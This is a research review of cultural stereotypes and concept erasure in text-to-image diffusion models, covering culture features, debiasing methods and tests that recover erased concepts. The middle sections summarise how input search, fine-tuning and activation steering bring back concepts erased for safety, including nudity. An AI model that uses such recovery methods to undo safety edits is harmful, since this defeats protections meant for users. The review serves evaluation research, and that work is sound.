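*Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite problem, that images show too little of a culture. When someone asks for "a traditional building" in Turkish, many models draw a generic or Western one. This need not contradict Holtermann and colleagues, because a prompt's language can change a picture without making it recognisably local. Kandinsky 3, for example, drew butterflies and dreamlike scenes for prompts in several languages.

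Shi and colleagues used 7,932 pictures from 15 language regions, each with two captions in the local language. One caption names only an object, and the other adds a cultural description, such as "Italian" before "architecture". Two vision-language models then had to name the region using only an image generated from a caption, with "unrecognisable" as a sixteenth option. For PEA-Diffusion, a multilingual image generator, the cultural description raised accuracy from 21.65% to 35.62%. The researchers conclude that the model has the cultural knowledge but doesn't use it unless the prompt includes a cultural description.

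To locate that knowledge, they measured how strongly each layer of the text encoder connects the cultural word to the noun:

contrast at layer l = average over caption pairs of (attention from cultural word to noun, with the cultural word − the same quantity without it)

The contrast peaked at layer 16 in PEA-Diffusion and at layer 14 in AltDiffusion, a second multilingual model. These layers may not be specific to culture, because a model has to link any adjective to its noun at some layer. Running the same test with "wooden" or "red" would help show whether they are.

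The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity at the peak layer. The autoencoder is a small network that splits the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They scored each feature by multiplying the share of prompts that activated it by its average strength when active. They kept the few highest-scoring features for each culture and dropped those that also responded strongly to captions without a cultural word. They call the remaining features "culture neurons", though these are features of the autoencoder and not single units of the original network.

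The main test was to switch these features off while the model generated images from prompts with the cultural description.

| Regions recognised correctly | PEA-Diffusion | AltDiffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing switched off | 35.62% | 44.54% |
| Random features switched off | 33.04% | 42.45% |
| Culture features switched off | 7.65% | 12.04% |

Guessing among 16 options would give 6.25%, so PEA-Diffusion's images lost nearly everything that identified a region. But the comparison with random features exaggerates how specific this drop is to culture features. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive most of the time, so switching off a random few does little, while the culture features were by definition active often and strongly. A fairer control would be to switch off equally active features unrelated to culture and check whether the images still show the right object.

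A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the features are specific to individual countries. The team kept the same neutral English prompt and starting noise, and activated the features for China, Japan, Italy, Germany and Ukraine in turn. The style of the picture changed each time, which general damage to the encoder could not have caused.

The team used these findings to build two remedies. The first multiplies the activity of the culture features by about seven or eight at sampling time. For captions without a cultural word, this raised recognition in PEA-Diffusion from 21.65% to 33.91%. The second trains a small extra module at the peak layer without changing the original weights, which raised recognition to 36.63%. On 100 captions from outside the dataset, amplification raised recognition only from 15% to 22%, while the module raised it to 35%.

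### Cultural knowledge and clichés in the same place

These results are discouraging for anyone trying to remove regional stereotypes, because the features that let a model draw a Japanese house may also be the ones that make it draw every Japanese person in a kimono. Switching them off would then remove both the stereotype and the model's knowledge of Japan, and amplifying them would strengthen both.

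Shi and colleagues recognised the risk of stereotyping. They define cultural cues as ones that suit the context and roughly match real-world statistics, and experts removed stereotyped pictures from their data. But they did not measure stereotypes in the generated images, and their measure of success favours clichés, because a kimono makes Japan easier to recognise than an office suit does. A model that put everyone in national costume could score very well. As the amplification increased, the images came closer to what the paper calls the "prototypical features" of each culture, which might improve pictures of buildings but stereotype people.

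Nobody has shown that the same features produce both the stereotypes in portraits of a country's people and the recognisable style of its buildings. Researchers could test this by gradually weakening the features and measuring, at each setting, the stereotype score for portraits and how often buildings are recognised as belonging to the country named in the prompt. If both fall together at every setting, the features are probably shared. If kimonos disappear while Japanese houses stay recognisable, some features carry the stereotype separately, and a developer could target them.

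### Turning a bias up or down

Two methods for other kinds of bias show how precise such targeting can be. One is DiffLens, from *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* by Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team despite the similar names. They tested it on gender, age and race, but not on nationality or region.

DiffLens applies a sparse autoencoder to the middle of the denoising network, then looks for the features that drive a bias. Activity alone is a poor guide, since a feature may be active in most pictures of women because most of them smile. DiffLens therefore trains a small classifier F to predict an attribute, such as male, from the features s. It moves the features gradually from a baseline s′ to their actual values and adds up each one's effect on the prediction:

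contribution of feature i = (sᵢ − s′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(s′ + α(s − s′))/∂sᵢ dα

During sampling, the method then scales or shifts the features with the largest contributions. For four occupations in Stable Diffusion, gender imbalance fell from 0.564 to 0.046, or from about 90:10 to 53:47. Age imbalance fell from 0.752 to 0.049, but racial imbalance fell only from 0.558 to 0.401. The team acknowledges that some racial features are hard to identify, which suggests the method would also struggle with nationality, whose visual cues are at least as varied.

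The effect of adjusting a model's features depends heavily on which features are chosen. In a model that generates faces without a prompt, adjusting the most active features increased gender imbalance from 0.226 to 0.303, while adjusting those with the largest contributions reduced it to 0.002. A feature can therefore correlate with an attribute but be nearly useless for controlling it. *Where Culture Fades* selected its features by activity, so the strength of its evidence depends mostly on its later tests on images.

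DiffLens also found features that affect more than one attribute, such as a sideways pose that affected both age and gender, apparently because the model often shows older men in profile. Adjusting the same features could reverse the face model's ratio of men to women from 3:7 to 7:3, so the method can shift a bias in either direction without deleting anything.

In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, which both use joint attention. They tested for gender bias, racial bias and the combination of the two in prompts about occupations, but did not test for regional stereotypes. To locate the bias, they ran pairs of prompts that differed only in gender or race, starting from the same noise. Early in image generation, they copied one layer's image activations from the first run into the second, then checked how closely the resulting image resembled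 the first run's. In FLUX.1, layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 had the largest effect.

Chen and colleagues infer from the attention patterns that early layers set the layout, middle layers add the attribute, and late layers spread it across the image. They also describe a feedback loop in Stable Diffusion 3. As a stereotyped figure forms, the encoding of a neutral prompt becomes more like the encoding of a prompt that names the stereotype, which could strengthen the stereotype further.

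FairFlow trains a small vector for each important layer and adds it to the image activity during the early steps. On 100 new occupations, the average balance score, where 1 means equal groups, rose from 0.128 to 0.548 on FLUX.1 and from 0.148 to 0.582 on Stable Diffusion 3. It also pushed the drifting text encoding back the other way. Chen and colleagues say that this neutralises the bias "at its root". Their own comparison on Stable Diffusion 3 gives reason for doubt:

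| Balance score | No intervention | Random layers | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.113 | 0.430 | 0.597 |
| Race | 0.176 | 0.506 | 0.656 |
| Gender and race | 0.156 | 0.398 | 0.494 |

Steering at random layers achieved 65% to 72% of the improvement from steering at the selected layers. The selected layers are good places to intervene, but the bias doesn't seem to have a single source, since steering at almost any layer reduces it. Locating the parts of a model that are sensitive to bias isn't enough to correct it either. In the same comparison, BiasNeuron, which locates bias-sensitive neurons and changes their weights, had an average score of 0.137 on Stable Diffusion 3, slightly below that of the unmodified model.

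### Why a strong effect is not removal

The studies differ in how far their evidence goes, and only some of them concern regions.

| Study | Attributes tested | Strongest claim supported | Why it doesn't show removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehdashtian and colleagues | Nationality, including dress and facial hair | Correlation | They changed nothing in the model |
| *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs* | Tropes linked to scripts | Causal influence | Ordinary prompts kept their encodings |
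| Holtermann and colleagues | Tropes linked to languages | Correlation | They located the effect but did not edit it |
| *Where Culture Fades* | Recognisable culture, not stereotypes | Causal influence | The features were off only during sampling |
| DiffLens | Gender, age, race | Causal influence | The same features can restore the bias |
| FairFlow | Gender, race | Causal influence | The weights stayed the same |

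The experiment that switched off culture features comes closest to a deletion. But even if a developer removed such features permanently and the images changed a lot, the association could survive elsewhere in the model. Suppose a model shows a turban in 1% of its images of people, and the word "Iranian" raises the odds in two ways. A feature in the text encoder multiplies them by 10, and a separate association in the denoising network multiplies them by 6. The combined odds are 60:99, so turbans appear in about 38% of images. Deleting the encoder feature reduces this to about 6%, which looks like near-complete success. But if a user raises the guidance from 1 to 2, the remaining factor of 6 applies twice, and the share rises to about 27%.

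## Attempts to bring back what was erased

The most direct way to check whether a concept is gone from a model is to try to bring it back. Researchers have tried this on models edited to remove objects, art styles, celebrities or nudity. None of the studies in this section tested a regional stereotype, so they apply to debiasing only by analogy. If rewording the prompt brings a concept back, it was still in the model, but a concept that returns after training on pictures of it may have come from those pictures.

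### Seven methods and four tests

Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Unified Concept Editing makes the concept's name act like another word. RECE repeats this kind of edit for encodings that would still produce the concept. Two of the methods are versions of ESD, which fine-tunes the denoising network until the name no longer steers it towards the concept. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes other layers. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, so the model gets worse at denoising pictures of the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often and then subtracts the resulting weight change, which is the opposite of adding a cultural vector. STEREO searches for inputs that still produce the concept and trains the model against them.

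A classifier then checked each edited model's images for the concept. The ordinary prompts contained only the concept's name. For the input search, the testers supplied example pictures, and a program searched for an encoded input that would make the model produce similar ones. In the completion test, the original model ran the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. In the noise test, the testers added extra noise during denoising and kept the best match from several attempts. No test changed the weights. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised concepts that the edit should not have affected.

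| Method | Ordinary prompts | Input search | Completion | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
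| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear to erase the concept when tested on ordinary prompts, but they differ in how well they withstand a search for inputs that bring it back. After Unified Concept Editing, the search brings the concept back almost to the 78% that the unedited model reaches. Because the search doesn't change the weights, the edited model must still be able to generate the concept, or at least assemble it from parts.

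The completion test is harder to interpret, because a picture's layout forms early and the half-finished image already contains some of what was erased. When the original model did the first ten steps instead of the first five, the rate for Unified Concept Editing rose to 62.1%. But the same head start brought back almost nothing after gradient ascent, so a half-finished image isn't enough by itself to restore what was erased.

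An erasure method that does well on one test may do poorly on another. In a test that searched for unusual prompt wordings, RECE kept the concept to 7.2%, compared with 58.2% in the input search. STEREO's completion rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model did ten steps. The task-vector model resisted the input search but produced a recognisable *Starry Night* when the testers gave it part of the painting to complete.

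### The cost of thorough erasure

Gradient ascent was the best at preventing recovery of erased concepts in most of these tests, but the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52.2% of that model's images, compared with 75.0% after Unified Concept Editing. The three methods that kept the input search's success rate below 10% all scored 60.4% or less on unrelated concepts, while the other four scored above 70%.

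The earlier distinction between avoidance and destruction may explain this. Unified Concept Editing leaves the layers that draw churches mostly unchanged, so it barely degrades pictures of other things. Gradient ascent changes the weights that draw churches, but those weights also draw towers, arched windows and other buildings, so it is hard to make the model worse at churches without making it worse at the rest.

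Damage also lowers the recovery rate directly, since a model that draws everything badly will draw churches badly too. But general damage can't be the whole explanation for gradient ascent's low rate, because the input search should then have brought the concept back in roughly half of the images, not in 0.6%.

In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme version of the trade-off. They took nine versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that different methods had edited to stop producing nudity, and trained a small add-on for each from a few example images. On prompts that all produced nudity in the original model, the ESD version produced it 20% of the time before the add-on was trained and 68% after. The share ended at 7% with EraseDiff, which fine-tunes the model to forget a concept while trying to preserve the rest, and stayed at 0% with Scissorhands,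 which retrains the weights most important to the concept. But both methods had already badly damaged the model before the add-on was trained. On everyday scenes, their FID (lower is better) was 233 and 129, compared with 17 for the original model, and the EraseDiff model kept drawing a clothed person.

One partial exception is AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder against prompts designed to evade the edit. Its recovery rate rose only from 8% to 25%, and its FID of 19 was close to the original model's. A low recovery rate means little without a measure of what else the model can draw, because a model that produces only noise would pass every recovery test.

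### Hidden knowledge or fresh learning

Liu and Zhang tested whether light fine-tuning could restore ten objects and five art styles that ESD or Unified Concept Editing had erased. They fine-tuned the models either on example pictures of the erased concept (the DreamBooth method) or without pictures, by running ESD's training in reverse. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the object.

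| Erased with | Original model | After erasure | After training on pictures | After reversed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

Liu and Zhang timed the training for only one object, a cassette player, and each kind of training took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. They conclude that the erased concepts had stayed in the model.

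Some of their own results suggest that training on pictures taught the model something new. After Unified Concept Editing and training on pictures, the classifier recognised a chain saw in 98.5% of images, compared with 77.3% for the original model. For Caravaggio's style, similarity to a written description was 0.226 in the original model and 0.971 after ESD and retraining. Knowledge still hidden in the model could explain a return to the original scores, but not scores so far above them.

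The reversed training looks like better evidence because it uses no pictures. It pushes the edited model towards a target built from noise predictions for the concept's name, but the paper is unclear about which model makes these predictions. The text describes them as signals within the edited model, but the formula uses θ, and the edited model is θ′. The concept's return is strong evidence that the edit had left it in place only if the predictions come from the edited model, because predictions from the original model would teach the concept again.

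Liu and Zhang report no comparison with a model never trained on the concept, and training one would take a lot of compute. Deeb and Roger (2024) found a control for language models that takes less. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* points out that the speed of relearning has no reliable baseline, since nobody knows how many training steps would count as fast. Deeb and Roger therefore applied unlearning methods to a set of independent facts, such as the years of historical events, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. The year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so any answers that returned must have come from the weights. For every method they tested that left the model's other abilities largely intact, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

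In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of control on small two-layer networks. The networks learn rules such as "answer yes if inputs 3, 7, 9 and 12 are all on, or if inputs 1, 8, 13 and 14 are". Each group of inputs stands for a concept, and the networks are small enough that its pattern can be read directly from the weights. The researchers erased one group until the network no longer detected it but still detected the others.

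After gradient ascent, the pattern for the erased group pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before. Retraining on that group brought the group back in a median of 7 rounds. For comparison, the researchers trained a new network to copy the old one's behaviour without any examples of the group, which needed 17 rounds. This gap is a measure of what gradient ascent had left behind. Retraining only on the other groups brought the erased one back in 46% of the gradient-ascent networks but in none of the new ones.

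This is a reason to be cautious about the good results for gradient ascent in Stable Diffusion, which came from tests that left the weights unchanged. But an image model is far more complicated than a two-layer network, and Kodama and colleagues chose settings that spared the other groups. The version that badly damaged Stable Diffusion may also have erased more.

### Concepts that return by accident

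Retraining on other material also brings back erased concepts in full-size image models. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of seven methods, then fine-tuned the edited models on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. They repeated the test with three erased objects (automobiles, ships and birds), fine-tuning on pictures of other things. The table shows four of the methods. MACE, the only one not described above, combines a direct edit of the cross-attention layers with fine-tuning.

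| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The testers supplied no picture of any erased celebrity, so the faces must have come from the weights. But an image generator produced the fine-tuning pictures. If that generator was the original Stable Diffusion, training on its pictures may have pulled the edited models back towards their old behaviour in general.

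Training on other names barely weakened Unified Concept Editing, though the method did worst in the input search by Lu and colleagues. The edit redirects a specific name, so training on different names is unlikely to undo it, but an input search can recover the erased content without using the name at all. A developer who ran only one of these tests would misjudge how thorough the edit was.

The same method worked poorly when Suriyakumar and colleagues used it to erase hate, violence, harassment and self-harm. Even before fine-tuning, a classifier flagged 64.9% of the images generated from prompts on these themes. The researchers suggest that the edit suits concepts tied closely to particular words, such as a celebrity's name. A country's name clearly triggers a regional stereotype, but the stereotype's content can be as diffuse as "looks poor".

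They also offer an explanation for a simplified, linear diffusion model:

push into the erased directions ≥ 2 · √(1 − αₜ) · √γ

Here αₜ falls as the noise increases, and γ measures the overlap between the directions that the new training changes and those that the edit erased. They conclude that any overlap brings some of the concept back. The formula supports a weaker claim, because γ is the smallest overlap, not the average. If even one direction of the new training is unrelated to the erased concept, γ is zero and the formula doesn't guarantee that any of the concept returns. The proof also assumes that the erasure was perfect, so anything the model gains in the erased directions is new, and the proof can't explain how a particular person's face survived.

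In one of their smaller findings, which is closer to stereotyping, some fine-tuned models drew an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as an automobile in a picture of an airplane. This happened in fewer than 1% of prompts, but it means that an erased concept can return as a detail nobody requested, as stereotyped details like sombreros do.

### Putting a direction back

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited edited models by changing their internal activity, leaving the weights and prompts as they were. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* covers six erasure methods and 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4: four objects, four art styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. The researchers compared the original model's responses to matched prompts, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene, and used sparse autoencoders to pick 30 features whose response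 to the concept had weakened after the edit. They added the original model's values for those features to the edited model's activity while it generated images. As a control, they added the same values to random features.

Of the 78 combinations of concept and method, 67 were suitable for testing, and the erased concept returned in 40 of them by the audit's criterion. It returned in 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but in only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted concepts. After Unified Concept Editing, "cat" returned in 76% of test images with the chosen features and in none with random ones. Monet's style did not return under any of the six methods.

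These figures are probably too high, because for each combination Shi and colleagues report the better of two ways of choosing the layers, judged on the same test images. They call the results exploratory. When they fixed everything in advance and repeated the cat test on new scenes, a detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for random features and 21 for the original model. In a separate sample, human raters found a recognisable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with 1 of 20 for random features. The effect is real but much smaller than 76% suggests. In a pilot on a newer model, FLUX.1-schnell, the erased concept was a breed of dog, which appeared in 11 of 48 images, compared with 8 for random features.

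Shi and colleagues caution that the direction itself carries information from the original model. An edit might delete everything that turns the word "cat" into cat-like activity but leave later layers able to turn such activity into fur and whiskers. Adding the direction would then produce a cat, even though the edited model could not produce one on its own. To check how much the direction supplies, they added an early version of it to a model that ESD had edited to remove cats, and prompted the model for dogs. A detector found cats in 29 of 40 images, compared with 3 for the random control. A successful recovery therefore shows that the edited model responds to the direction, but not how much the model has retained.

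The failure to bring back Monet is just as hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues write that a failed recovery is "never a certificate that the concept is gone". When they used a denser direction, built from the whole difference in activity instead of 30 features, the detector found Monet's style in 88% of images after ESD-u, though these images had the brushwork without the composition.

### What carries over to regional stereotypes

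Ordinary prompts are not enough to test a debiasing edit, for the same reason they are not enough to test an erasure. Seven edits that all looked successful on such prompts turned out to differ enormously, and the argument applies as much to a link between Mexico and sombreros as to a church. Gandikota and colleagues also used one formula both to erase art styles and to balance the people shown for each profession, so an input that avoids the edited words would probably get around that kind of debiasing edit too.

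Making a model draw an erased concept is not a suitable test of recovery for debiasing, because a corrected model should still draw a sombrero on request. Even with a perfectly corrected model, a search for an input that produces a sombrero would succeed. Adding a sombrero direction to the model's internal activity would also produce one, as would having the model finish a picture that already contains a sombrero's outline.

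Tests that supply no information about the stereotyped attribute are a better guide to whether debiasing has removed it. Rewording the prompt, changing the guidance setting and fine-tuning on unrelated pictures do not specify what a Mexican man wears. If any of these brings back sombreros more often than the scene warrants, the correction has failed.

Thoroughly removing a stereotype could damage the model less than thoroughly erasing an object. Gradient ascent did its damage by making the model worse at drawing something, and correcting a default doesn't require that. But the damage could be greater if the model needs the features that carry the stereotype to recognise the country at all. The results on cats and churches can't settle this, and nearly all of them come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, so they are weak evidence about how edits behave in current systems.

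### An outline of the missing experiment

A recovery test for regional stereotypes would start with perhaps twenty of them, such as turbans for Iranians and sombreros for Mexicans, each with a measured real-world share. It would compare four models:

| Model | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The original | Shows the stereotypes at full strength |
| The original with a corrective instruction in every prompt | A known case of suppression, which the test must detect |
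| The model with edited weights | The one under test |
| A model trained from scratch on captions without the stereotypes | Shows how fast a model learns them afresh |

The testers would first measure each model's stereotype score on a wide range of prompts not used in the editing, including weddings, workplaces and long descriptions. They would repeat this at several guidance settings, without the corrective instruction, and after fine-tuning on pictures unrelated to any of the countries. They would also check that each model can still draw a sombrero on request, gives mariachi musicians their hats and portrays other countries no worse than before, because a low score might otherwise only reflect damage to the model.

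The last step would adapt the control from Deeb and Roger. The testers would retrain the edited model on pictures that restore half of the stereotypes, then look for the other half. The model from scratch would get the same pictures. It is needed because stereotypes are less independent than dates. A model that sees Mexicans in sombreros and Scots in kilts may learn a general rule that people from named countries wear traditional dress, and apply it to Iranians. The comparison separates the two effects:

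hidden remainder = rise in the edited model's score − rise in the score of the model from scratch

In an invented example, retraining on the other stereotypes raises the turban score from 2 to 35 points in the edited model and from 1 to 12 in the model trained from scratch. Of the edited model's 33-point rise, 11 points are new learning, because the model trained from scratch rose by the same amount, and the other 22 are a sign of what the edit left in the weights. A difference close to zero, together with scores that stayed low in all the other tests, would be good evidence of removal, at least for the amount of retraining tested.

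The test would need many images. With 1,000 images per prompt type and a true share of 5%, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, enough to detect a return of the sombreros but not to confirm a real share of 0.2%. The classifier that guided the editing should not also judge the images, since Shen and colleagues saw a network learn to influence its own classifier. People from each country should check a sample, especially for new tropes that have replaced old ones.

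The main obstacle is having to train a model from scratch, which few research groups could afford at the size of a commercial system. A smaller model would do for a first attempt. Researchers could also invent a country, give its people an unusual hat in the captions of one model's training data but not another's, and then try to remove the link between the country and the hat from the first model. They would have to plant the link during the main training, because Deeb and Roger found signs that facts taught in later fine-tuning are harder to recover after unlearning than facts from the original training. An edit could therefore look more thorough on a stereotype added by fine-tuning than it would be on a real one.
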